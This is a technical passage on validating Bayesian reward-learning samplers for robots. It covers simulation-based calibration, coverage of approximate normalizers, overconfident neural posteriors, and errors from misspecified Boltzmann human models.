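The test does not require the exact posterior. An exact sampler produces a flat histogram, apart from chance, because given the demonstrations, the true θ and the 99 posterior draws are 100 independent draws from the same distribution, so the true θ is equally likely to have any rank among them.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* explains how the shape of an uneven histogram indicates what went wrong. If the posteriors are too narrow, the truth falls near or beyond the extremes of the draws too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they were half as wide as they should be, the lowest and highest 5% of ranks would each contain 21% of the truths. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. If the draws are generally too high, the truth ranks too low and the histogram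 slopes.

Correlated draws from a Markov chain also cause spikes at both ends of the histogram, even if the chain has the right target. Thinning the chain until the remaining draws are nearly independent fixes this. The bin counts also vary by chance, by an amount that depends on the number of simulated people. With 1,000 people and 20 bins, a perfect sampler puts about 50 people in each bin, but chance alone can produce counts between roughly 33 and 68.

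Step 2 is difficult in robotics because simulating people's choices requires exact draws from the Boltzmann model, as the exchange algorithm does. If the designer simulates them with the same short Markov chain that double MH uses, the simulated data and the sampler can share an error, and the test can miss it. The curvature diagnostic can fail in the same way.

### How the quick approximations distort coverage

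In the one-number example, we can work out how often each approximation's central 90% interval contains the true θ. We draw the true θ uniformly from 0 to 20, and each simulated person gives three demonstrations.

| Treatment of Z(θ) | Truth inside the interval | Truth below it | Truth above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Left out | 5% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Maximum | 52% | 0.2% | 48% |

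When Z is omitted, the interval nearly always lies above 18, so it almost never contains a true θ below that. The maximum approximation errs low, with an interval that never extends above 19 and most often misses large values of θ. Both approximations give sloping histograms because each misses almost entirely on one side, so just widening the intervals would be a poor fix.

Adding the slope factor to the maximum removes most of the error. For the three demonstrations that add up to 2.4, the corrected approximation gives an interval from 2.3 to 12.8, which has a probability of about 84% under the exact posterior. The approximation improves for larger θ.

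A fixed library of ten uniform draws tends to shift the posterior toward values of θ that are too high. In a little over a third of the simulated cases, all ten draws lie below the average of the demonstrations, so the likelihood keeps rising up to θ = 20. Double MH with short inner chains that start at the demonstrations gives posteriors that are too wide, which produces a humped histogram.

### What a passed test leaves open

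As with coverage, a robot that reports the prior passes the rank test, and so does ABC with a tolerance so large that it accepts everything. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed that this limitation, which researchers had long thought unavoidable, comes from ranking only the parameters. The test can instead rank any quantity that depends on both the parameters and the data, and they recommend the likelihood of the data. If a robot reports the prior, the demonstrations are usually more probable under the true θ than under the robot's draws, so the likelihood at the true θ ranks too high.

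This remedy is difficult to use in reward learning because the likelihood contains the intractable Z(θ). Ranking the reward of the demonstrations without Z is valid but can be useless. In the one-number example, that reward is θ times a positive total, so it ranks the draws exactly as θ does. A simpler check, which doesn't need Z, looks separately at the people whose demonstrations were high. If the robot's posterior is just the prior, their true θ will rank too high.

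Flat histograms for each parameter can also hide errors in how the parameters vary together. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which tested a close relative of the Boltzmann model with 999 simulations, states this limitation. Suppose a robot is uncertain about two reward parameters, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A posterior that ignores only the correlation passes the test for each parameter, but it overstates the standard deviation of their difference by a factor of about three and understates that of their sum. So if the robot has to choose between two trajectories, the difference in their rewards is a good quantity to rank.

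Coverage figures alone are a weaker check than ranks, because too many misses on one side of an interval can offset too few on the other. *Generative Modeling* (2025) tested a neural method on 2,000 held-out simulations of an Ebola model. The ranks showed errors in the shape of the posterior for three parameters that the coverage figures missed.

#### One data set and real people

Even a perfect result is an average over the prior and the simulated demonstrations, so a sampler could do well for most people and badly for the one teaching the robot. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the test for the observed data. It draws "true" values from the posterior given the real demonstrations, simulates further demonstrations from each value, runs the inference on the real and simulated demonstrations together, and ranks the true values as before.

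The conditional test concentrates on the relevant part of the parameter space, but it draws its "true" values from the posterior being tested. Suppose a designer leaves out Z and has the demonstrations that add up to 2.4. The "true" values then lie close to 20, where this mistake does less damage. After three more simulated demonstrations, about a quarter of the "true" values fall in the lowest 5% of ranks, compared with 95% in the ordinary test. Both tests detect the mistake, but the ordinary one shows it much more clearly, so the conditional test works best as a supplement to it.

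Neither version shows whether the intervals would contain real people's rewards. Their θ is usually unknown, and as Modrák and colleagues point out, the test cannot detect differences between the model and the process that produced the real data. User studies that assign people a reward to teach partly avoid this problem. Hoegerman and Losey's ten participants each taught nine assigned values, so 90 intervals could have been compared with a known θ. If the 90 cases were independent, the measured coverage would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The actual error would be larger because each person contributed nine cases.

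### What reward-learning papers measure

Reward-learning papers seldom report coverage. Most measure the error of the posterior mean, the regret of the resulting behavior, or how well the learner predicts new behavior. Some examine the posterior itself, but with measures that can favor overconfidence because they improve as the posterior narrows, even if it is wrong. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures how quickly the posterior contracts as data arrive. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior's entropy, which is lower for a narrower distribution.

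The same study shows why a robot should choose its questions by its uncertainty about the reward rather than about the person's actions. One of its grid worlds has a "jail" state that no action can leave. The person's actions there are completely unpredictable and carry no information about the reward. When the robot asked for demonstrations where the person's actions were hardest to predict, it asked about the jail every time and learned nothing. A rule based on expected information about the reward avoided the jail, but it relies on the posterior having roughly the right width.

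*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Chan and van der Schaar's variational method, though much faster than MCMC, gave uncertainty estimates that were unreliable for active learning. The researchers went back to MCMC and reran the sampler from scratch after every new demonstration.

#### Coverage in 100 grid worlds

The most direct evidence comes from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), which introduces QVIRL, a variational method that approximates the posterior over Q-values and derives the rewards from it. The researchers generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids with a normally distributed reward in each state, and simulated five demonstrations of five steps in each grid at β = 2. They checked how often 90% intervals contained the true values.

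| Method | True state rewards | True action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (MCMC) | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Chan and van der Schaar's method | 52.1% | 72.7% |

The older variational method is clearly overconfident, even though the researchers tuned it for closeness to the MCMC posterior on ten separate grids. It ties the reward to a single estimate of the Q-values, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which policy is best. One setting controls how tightly the two are tied. If it is too low, the posterior returns to the prior, and if it is too high, the posterior collapses to nearly a point. In a separate test of active learning, the older method stopped improving after about ten questions, while QVIRL nearly matched MCMC.

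QVIRL's own result needs more caution because good average coverage could hide errors in the states that the demonstrations are most informative about. The 25 demonstrated steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 states. For many of the unvisited states, the posterior probably stays close to the prior, which has the right coverage automatically.

A test of cautious planning did find a difference. The researchers had each method choose the policy with the best average return in the worst 10% of cases under its own posterior, then scored the policies under the MCMC posterior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward, QVIRL's policy scored 49.7 in the worst 10% of cases and the MCMC policy scored 62.1. The researchers take this as a sign that QVIRL's tails are less accurate than its mean, which matters because a risk bound depends on the tails.

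The experiment also does not test any method for handling an intractable normalizer, because it models one action at a time. No published study appears to compare the coverage of exchange, double MH, pseudo-marginal sampling and the robotics approximations for the trajectory-level Boltzmann model.

### Overconfident neural posteriors

Researchers have measured coverage more thoroughly for neural methods that learn from simulations. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested neural and ABC methods on seven problems, including epidemics, queues and gravitational waves, with budgets of 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every method gave overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. Small budgets made this worse, but large ones did not guarantee good coverage.

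ABC was overconfident on some problems even though it used the full data as its summary statistic, which loses no information. A positive tolerance can shift the posterior as well as widen it. Noisy ABC corrects this but reduces accuracy.

The study also shows why such tests are rare for methods that repeat inference from scratch for each new data set. Hermans and colleagues had to run inference on 300 data sets for every budget, which took about 2,800 days of processor time for a typical method. A network that accepts any data set took about 200 days of processor time, because once trained it can process thousands of test cases without new simulations. The difference could be larger for a robot. A corrected double MH run with three demonstrations takes about three million simulated trajectories, so a rank test with 1,000 simulated people would take about three billion.

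#### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to train several networks and average their posteriors, which gives a wider posterior where the networks disagree. In Hermans and colleagues' tests, averages over five networks consistently had higher coverage than single networks, although some were still overconfident. Training each network on a different resample of the simulations worked less reliably, possibly because each network then had fewer distinct training examples.

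*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes balancing, a method that adds a penalty during training to favor cautious posteriors. The resulting posteriors were often close to calibrated or too wide. Delaunoy argues that too much uncertainty does less harm in science than too little, because it only fails to rule out a wrong value, while too little can rule out the right one. The same argument applies to a robot deciding whether it is safe to act, but a robot that is far too uncertain may keep asking questions whose answers it already has.

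Bayesian neural networks are meant for cases where few simulations are available. They replace one trained network with a distribution over networks that fit the simulations about equally well. Delaunoy and colleagues choose the starting distribution so that, before any training, the networks' average output is the prior over the parameters. The method therefore starts out calibrated and moves away from the prior only as simulations accumulate. On their benchmarks, it stayed well calibrated with as few as tens of simulations. This would suit robots with slow simulations, although computing a distribution over a network's weights is difficult.

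A designer can also correct the regions after training. If a network's 97% regions contain the truth 90% of the time in simulation, the robot can report them as 90% regions. This corrects the average coverage without changing the shape of the posterior, so the regions can still be too small for some people and too large for others. Some researchers instead penalize poor coverage during training or use conformal prediction, which sets the size of a region from errors on held-out cases.

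By 2026, these remedies had reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) trained one model per task on 30,000 simulations and checked it with 1,000 new cases. Coverage was close to correct on most tasks, but the posterior was clearly overconfident on a task with 92 irrelevant noise measurements. A robot's recorded trajectory can also contain many measurements unrelated to the reward, so good results on other benchmarks do not remove the need to test calibration on the robot's own task.

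### The missing experiment

A direct comparison of the methods needs a task where Z is computable but the samplers can run without it, such as a grid world with deterministic motion. Soft value iteration gives Z and exact trajectory samples there, and two or three terrain features are few enough to compute the exact posterior on a fine grid of reward parameters. The map should include an obstacle with good routes on both sides, to reveal inner chains that cannot move from one route to the other.

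The experimenters should draw each simulated person's demonstrations from the exact trajectory sampler, never from a method's own inner chain. Each person should give K = 1, 3, 10 or 30 demonstrations, at three values of β that produce behavior ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal. The larger values of K are essential because some errors grow with the data, such as the error from reusing a single simulated trajectory in double MH. With a linear reward, the experimenters should fix the length of θ, because otherwise changing β has the same effect as changing the prior on θ.

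All methods should learn from the same people and use the same number of simulated trajectories, for example 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million per person. Neural methods should be compared twice, once counting all their training trajectories toward one person and once dividing them among everyone the robot will learn from. For a robot that will learn from 1,000 people, 100,000 training trajectories come to 100 per person. The comparison should also include the repaired version of double MH with K separate inner chains, and ordinary Metropolis-Hastings with the true Z. If ordinary Metropolis-Hastings fails the rank test, either the test is faulty or the chains are too short.

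For each person, the experimenters would rank the true value of every reward parameter, the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the difference in reward between two trajectories the robot might have to choose from. They should report interval width alongside coverage, so that a method cannot do well by returning the prior.

With 1,000 people for each combination of K and β, the standard error of 90% coverage is about one percentage point. Checking the tail bounds that a cautious robot would use takes closer to 10,000 people per combination, because a correct 99% bound fails for only about ten people in 1,000, give or take three.

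## Whether exact inference matters when people are not Boltzmann-rational

A sampler can pass every rank test and still give wrong inferences about real people, because they may not follow the Boltzmann model. Critics of exact methods conclude that the effort is misdirected, since simulating more trajectories cannot correct a wrong assumption about the person. A person may misjudge gravity, overlook an option or attend to only part of a task, and any of these can distort the inferred reward more than a decent approximation of Z(θ) would.

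Defenders of exact methods can accept all of this, because they argue that exact inference helps designers find the source of errors. If a robot's 90% intervals contain people's true rewards only 60% of the time, either the sampler or the human model could be at fault. A designer who does not know the sampler's error cannot tell which one to repair, or whether a new human model is better than the old one.

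### An exact posterior for the wrong person

When the model is wrong, the posterior still narrows as demonstrations accumulate. It concentrates on the θ whose predictions are closest to the person's actual behavior in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the real probabilities to the predicted ones. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) bases its account of misspecified learners on this result. If the closest θ is not the true one, the credible interval shrinks around a wrong value.

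In the one-number example, suppose the person has θ = 5 and β = 2, but the designer sets β = 1. Behavior depends only on the product βθ, which is 10, so the robot infers a θ near 10. After 100 demonstrations, its 90% interval typically runs from about 8.5 to 11.8, and the true value is five standard deviations from the center. The table shows how often the central 90% interval of the exact posterior contains the true θ.

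| Demonstrations | Robot assumes β = 2 (correct) | Robot assumes β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 60% |
| 10 | 88% | 24% |
| 30 | 89% | 1% |

Comparing predicted and actual behavior can't reveal this mistake, because θ = 10 with β = 1 predicts the person's behavior perfectly. *Epistemic Traps* calls a model misspecified when its minimum KL divergence is above zero. Here the minimum is zero, so the model doesn't count as misspecified, and the designer needs outside information about θ or β to detect the mistake.

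Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, resolve the same ambiguity in two-player games by assuming that the length of the reward vector is known. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated randomness of the players is off by the same factor, but the direction of the reward vector is still right. In simulations, the directional error stayed low even when the assumed length was off by a factor of ten. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the action-level Boltzmann model, a learner with unlimited data but the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly.

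The scale still matters if the robot must weigh the inferred reward against something in fixed units. Suppose each unit of lift also adds a known penalty of 7 for the risk of spilling. With θ = 5 the cup should stay on the table, but a robot that infers θ = 10 lifts it to shoulder height.

Fixing the length of θ, as Brown and colleagues do, moves the error from the scale of θ to the width of the posterior. Suppose two features vary independently over the possible trajectories, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This distribution is rotationally symmetric, so Z is the same for every θ of length one and can be left out without error. If the designer's β is twice the person's, the posterior for the direction of θ is centered correctly but is as narrow as if every demonstration had been counted twice. With many demonstrations, this error in the human model alone lowers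 the coverage of the 90% intervals to about 76%.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether estimating β from data helps. The experiments used grid worlds with colored cells and 1,000 candidate rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly, so any loss from a wrong β came from the human model and not from a sampler.

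To calibrate β, Ghosal and colleagues had a simulated person give five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, and the robot chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The robot then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and "e-stops", in which the person chooses when to halt the robot. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default β = 1 and did nearly as well as the true β.

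They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with people who undervalued the future and with those who cared mostly about the most intense moment. It did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and no single β described them well across different rewards.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. A high β makes the robot treat a person's mistakes as strong evidence, and the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with β whenever the person makes a suboptimal choice. Even when the person is optimal, the true reward does not always maximize the likelihood. Ghosal and colleagues also state that it does for any assumed β, but their proof leaves out the normalizer. In the one-number example, an optimal person with θ = 5 always lifts the cup to 1, but the likelihood of that choice, e^θ / Z(θ), keeps rising up to θ = 20.

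The choice of β also affects which questions a robot asks. In simulation, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were noisy, and less informative when people were reliable. In a user study, seven volunteers gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. For each reward, the robot fitted β to the feedback on the other four. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The study was small, and it measured regret rather than posterior coverage.

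*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also found that, with few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable expert (a lower β) than the real one. The experiment used four values of β, from nearly random to optimal behavior, and tested every combination of true and assumed value over 30 runs. It measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, so this result too is evidence about behavior and not about intervals.

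Estimating β at the trajectory level again requires the intractable normalizer Z, because Z depends on β as well as θ. Suppose the designer tells a person to act as if θ = 5 and gets the usual three heights, which average 0.8. The likelihood peaks where βθ = 4.8, so the estimate of β is 0.96. Without Z, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so the estimate is the largest value the designer allows. With the best-trajectory approximation, the estimate is zero. Getting Z wrong therefore spoils the calibration meant to correct the human model. But with a linear reward, Z depends only on the product βθ, so one emulator that covers the plausible products works for both unknowns.

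### Attention, bias and practice

A single β assumes that a person is equally careful about everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own coefficient, so that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Someone carrying coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. Demonstrations identify only the products βᵢθᵢ, and a product near zero could mean either that the person does not care about the laptop or that they were not paying attention to it. A wrong β for one feature changes the direction of the inferred θ, so the guarantee that policies keep their ranking no longer applies.

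Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It names those features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, this method recovered rewards better than asking random questions or passively collecting more demonstrations. The new demonstrations supply outside information that separates βᵢ from θᵢ, which a better sampler could not supply.

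*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) varies β across people's comparisons of language-model responses. Another language model is used to estimate how likely each comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias, and β is set near 0 for suspect comparisons and near 1 for trustworthy ones. In most of the tests, three of every four training labels favored the biased response. Models trained with the adjusted β still chose the unbiased response more often than models trained without it.

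This depends heavily on the judge. If biased labels outnumber correct ones three to one, the total evidence favors the right answer only when the biased labels' β is less than a third of the correct labels' β. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples per type of bias to correct cases where the judge had the direction backward. The normalizer has only two terms here, so changing β for every answer takes almost no extra computation.

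A model of someone who is still learning a task has to change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models the person as following the Boltzmann rule with a mistaken reward estimate that approaches the true reward. The paper stresses that the Boltzmann rule alone describes a failure to optimize and does not model learning.

Another option is to model what the person believes. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a person compares two segments of behavior by the reward within each segment plus the value they expect afterward. Two people with the same goal can then choose differently because only one of them thinks the robot can move through walls. The learner recovered the same reward from both people's choices. It learned faster when the two segments ended in the same state, because the expected future values are then equal and cancel.

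### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann model also assumes that the robot knows which options the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy package. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheap ones infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

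They simulated such mistakes in four 20 × 20 grid worlds with lava and a goal, with 24 cases of each type of mistake. Robots that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, and robots that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. The median regret was zero for every type, because most mistakes did not change the best policy. The worst results came when the options the robot assumed only partly overlapped with the options the person had, and the best option was one the robot wrongly assumed was available to the person. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst one available, and the robot learns the opposite of the true reward.

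Freedman and colleagues also prove that the gains and losses from mistakes about the choice set cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from the true set and the assumed one, and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. A designer who always includes every feasible trajectory can err only by assuming too many, so the theorem offers little reassurance in that case.

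In the one-number example, suppose the person cannot lift the cup above 0.9 and the robot does not know this. With θ = 5, the average height is 0.71 instead of 0.81, and the robot's estimate settles at about 2.8. The estimate cannot settle above 10, no matter how strongly the person wants the cup high. If the limit is 0.4 and the prior allows negative values, the estimate settles near −3.3, as if the person wanted the cup low.

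A rough approximation of Z can even correct this kind of mistake, if the trajectories it leaves out are ones the person never considered.

### How far small modeling errors spread

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the most pessimistic answer. They compare rewards after removing differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies. If the learner's discount factor or environment model is even slightly wrong, then for some true rewards it infers a reward at least 60 degrees from the true one.

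The proof for discounting relies on rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. Adding such a term never changes the behavior of a person with discount factor γ. If the robot's discount factor is off by 0.01 and Φ is around 1,000, the term no longer cancels and leaves errors of around 10 at each step. The theorem therefore depends on allowing arbitrary rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the set contains the true one. Using linear rewards with a few features is one such restriction.

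Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny change to the human model at exactly the observed actions can cause a very large error in the best-fitting reward. But if the log-likelihood curves downward everywhere by at least c, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the person and the model.

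The bound can be loose when behavior gives little information about θ. In the one-number example with a person twice as consistent as assumed, the divergence is 0.187 and the smallest curvature between 0 and 20 is 0.0025. The bound then allows an error of about 12, while the actual error is 5. The flat likelihood gives the exact posterior its long tail and also makes the estimate sensitive to modeling errors.

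Hong and colleagues collected demonstrations of the video game Lunar Lander from ten people, who often crashed because they did not allow for gravity. They trained a network on these demonstrations and treated it as the true human model. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play toward this network, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily. This supports working on better human models, though the network only approximates the ten people.

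*Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that were given a simulated person's bias with learners that assumed Boltzmann behavior. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann behavior reduced accuracy far more than the differences between the biases did. In one grid world, a shortsighted person went to a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to notice, and the Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good. This is strong evidence for the critics' premise that the human model matters, but the study did not compare the effect of a wrong human model with that of a bad normalizer.

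### When the two errors mix

In the one-number example, a person with θ = 5 and β = 2 lifts the cup to 0.90 on average, while the model with β = 1 predicts 0.81. An approximate normalizer would shift the estimate as much only if it caused an error of 0.09 in the average behavior. With a library of 100 uniform draws, the error is typically only 0.02, so the critics are right here that the wrong β matters more than the approximation. If behavior consists of ten such numbers, however, the same accuracy takes more than 200,000 draws. Leaving out Z altogether is worse than getting β wrong by a factor of two.

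On a real robot, the two errors can be hard to tell apart. If a person is far more consistent than the assumed β implies, the inferred θ moves to the end of its range. A stored library of poor trajectories has the same effect, so the designer might raise β when the fault is in the library.

Sampling error can also cancel the error from a wrong β. In the two-feature case where the designer's β is twice the person's, double MH can be run with inner chains so short that half of the simulated behaviors are still the demonstrations they started from. With small outer steps, this halves the weight of the evidence, which exactly offsets the doubled β and returns coverage to 90%. Lengthening the inner chains makes the sampler more accurate but lowers coverage to 76%, so coverage alone is a misleading measure of the sampler's quality here.

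Inexact simulation can hide a misfit. Suppose a person lifts the cup to exactly 0.8 thirty times out of habit. The exact posterior depends only on the total of the heights, so it is the same as for thirty varied heights with that average. But at θ = 4.8 the model predicts heights with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the demonstrated heights do not vary at all. Comparing the demonstrations with exact simulations makes the misfit obvious. Short chains that start at the demonstrations also produce heights close to 0.8, so the model appears to fit.

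The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for experiments on small tasks, such as Ghosal and colleagues' grid worlds, where exact inference is feasible and any remaining error must come from the human model. On a deployed robot, it makes sense to reduce the normalizer's error until it is small compared with the plausible error in β and in the set of options. Reducing it further would barely change the robot's inferences. That threshold becomes stricter as demonstrations accumulate and errors in Z compound.

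Likelihood-free methods let a designer accept some inference error in exchange for a better human model. With ABC, the designer can account for an unknown limit on the person's reach just by adding it to the simulator. In the one-number example, a tolerance of 0.1 moves the posterior mean by about 0.1, whereas ignoring a limit of 0.9 moves the long-run estimate from 5 to 2.8. But the total height is no longer a sufficient summary, because a low total could mean a short reach or a weak preference. The robot also has to match the highest lift, which takes more simulations. Each further quirk in the human model adds an unknown to estimate from the same few demonstrations, so the posterior for θ usually widens even with exact inference.
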